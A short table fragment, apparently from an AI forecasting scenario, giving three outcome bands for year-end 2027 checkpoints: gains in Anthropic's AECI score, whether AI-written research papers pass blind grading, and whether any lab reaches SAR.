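| 31 December | Rise in Anthropic's best AECI score during 2027 | Under 7 points | 7 to 35 points | Over 35 points, most of it after June |
| 31 December | Open-ended research papers, graded blind | AI's still fail | Some of AI's pass, mostly with human direction | AI's pass as often as those of good human researchers |
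| 31 December | Has any lab reached SAR? | No | Unlikely | Likely |
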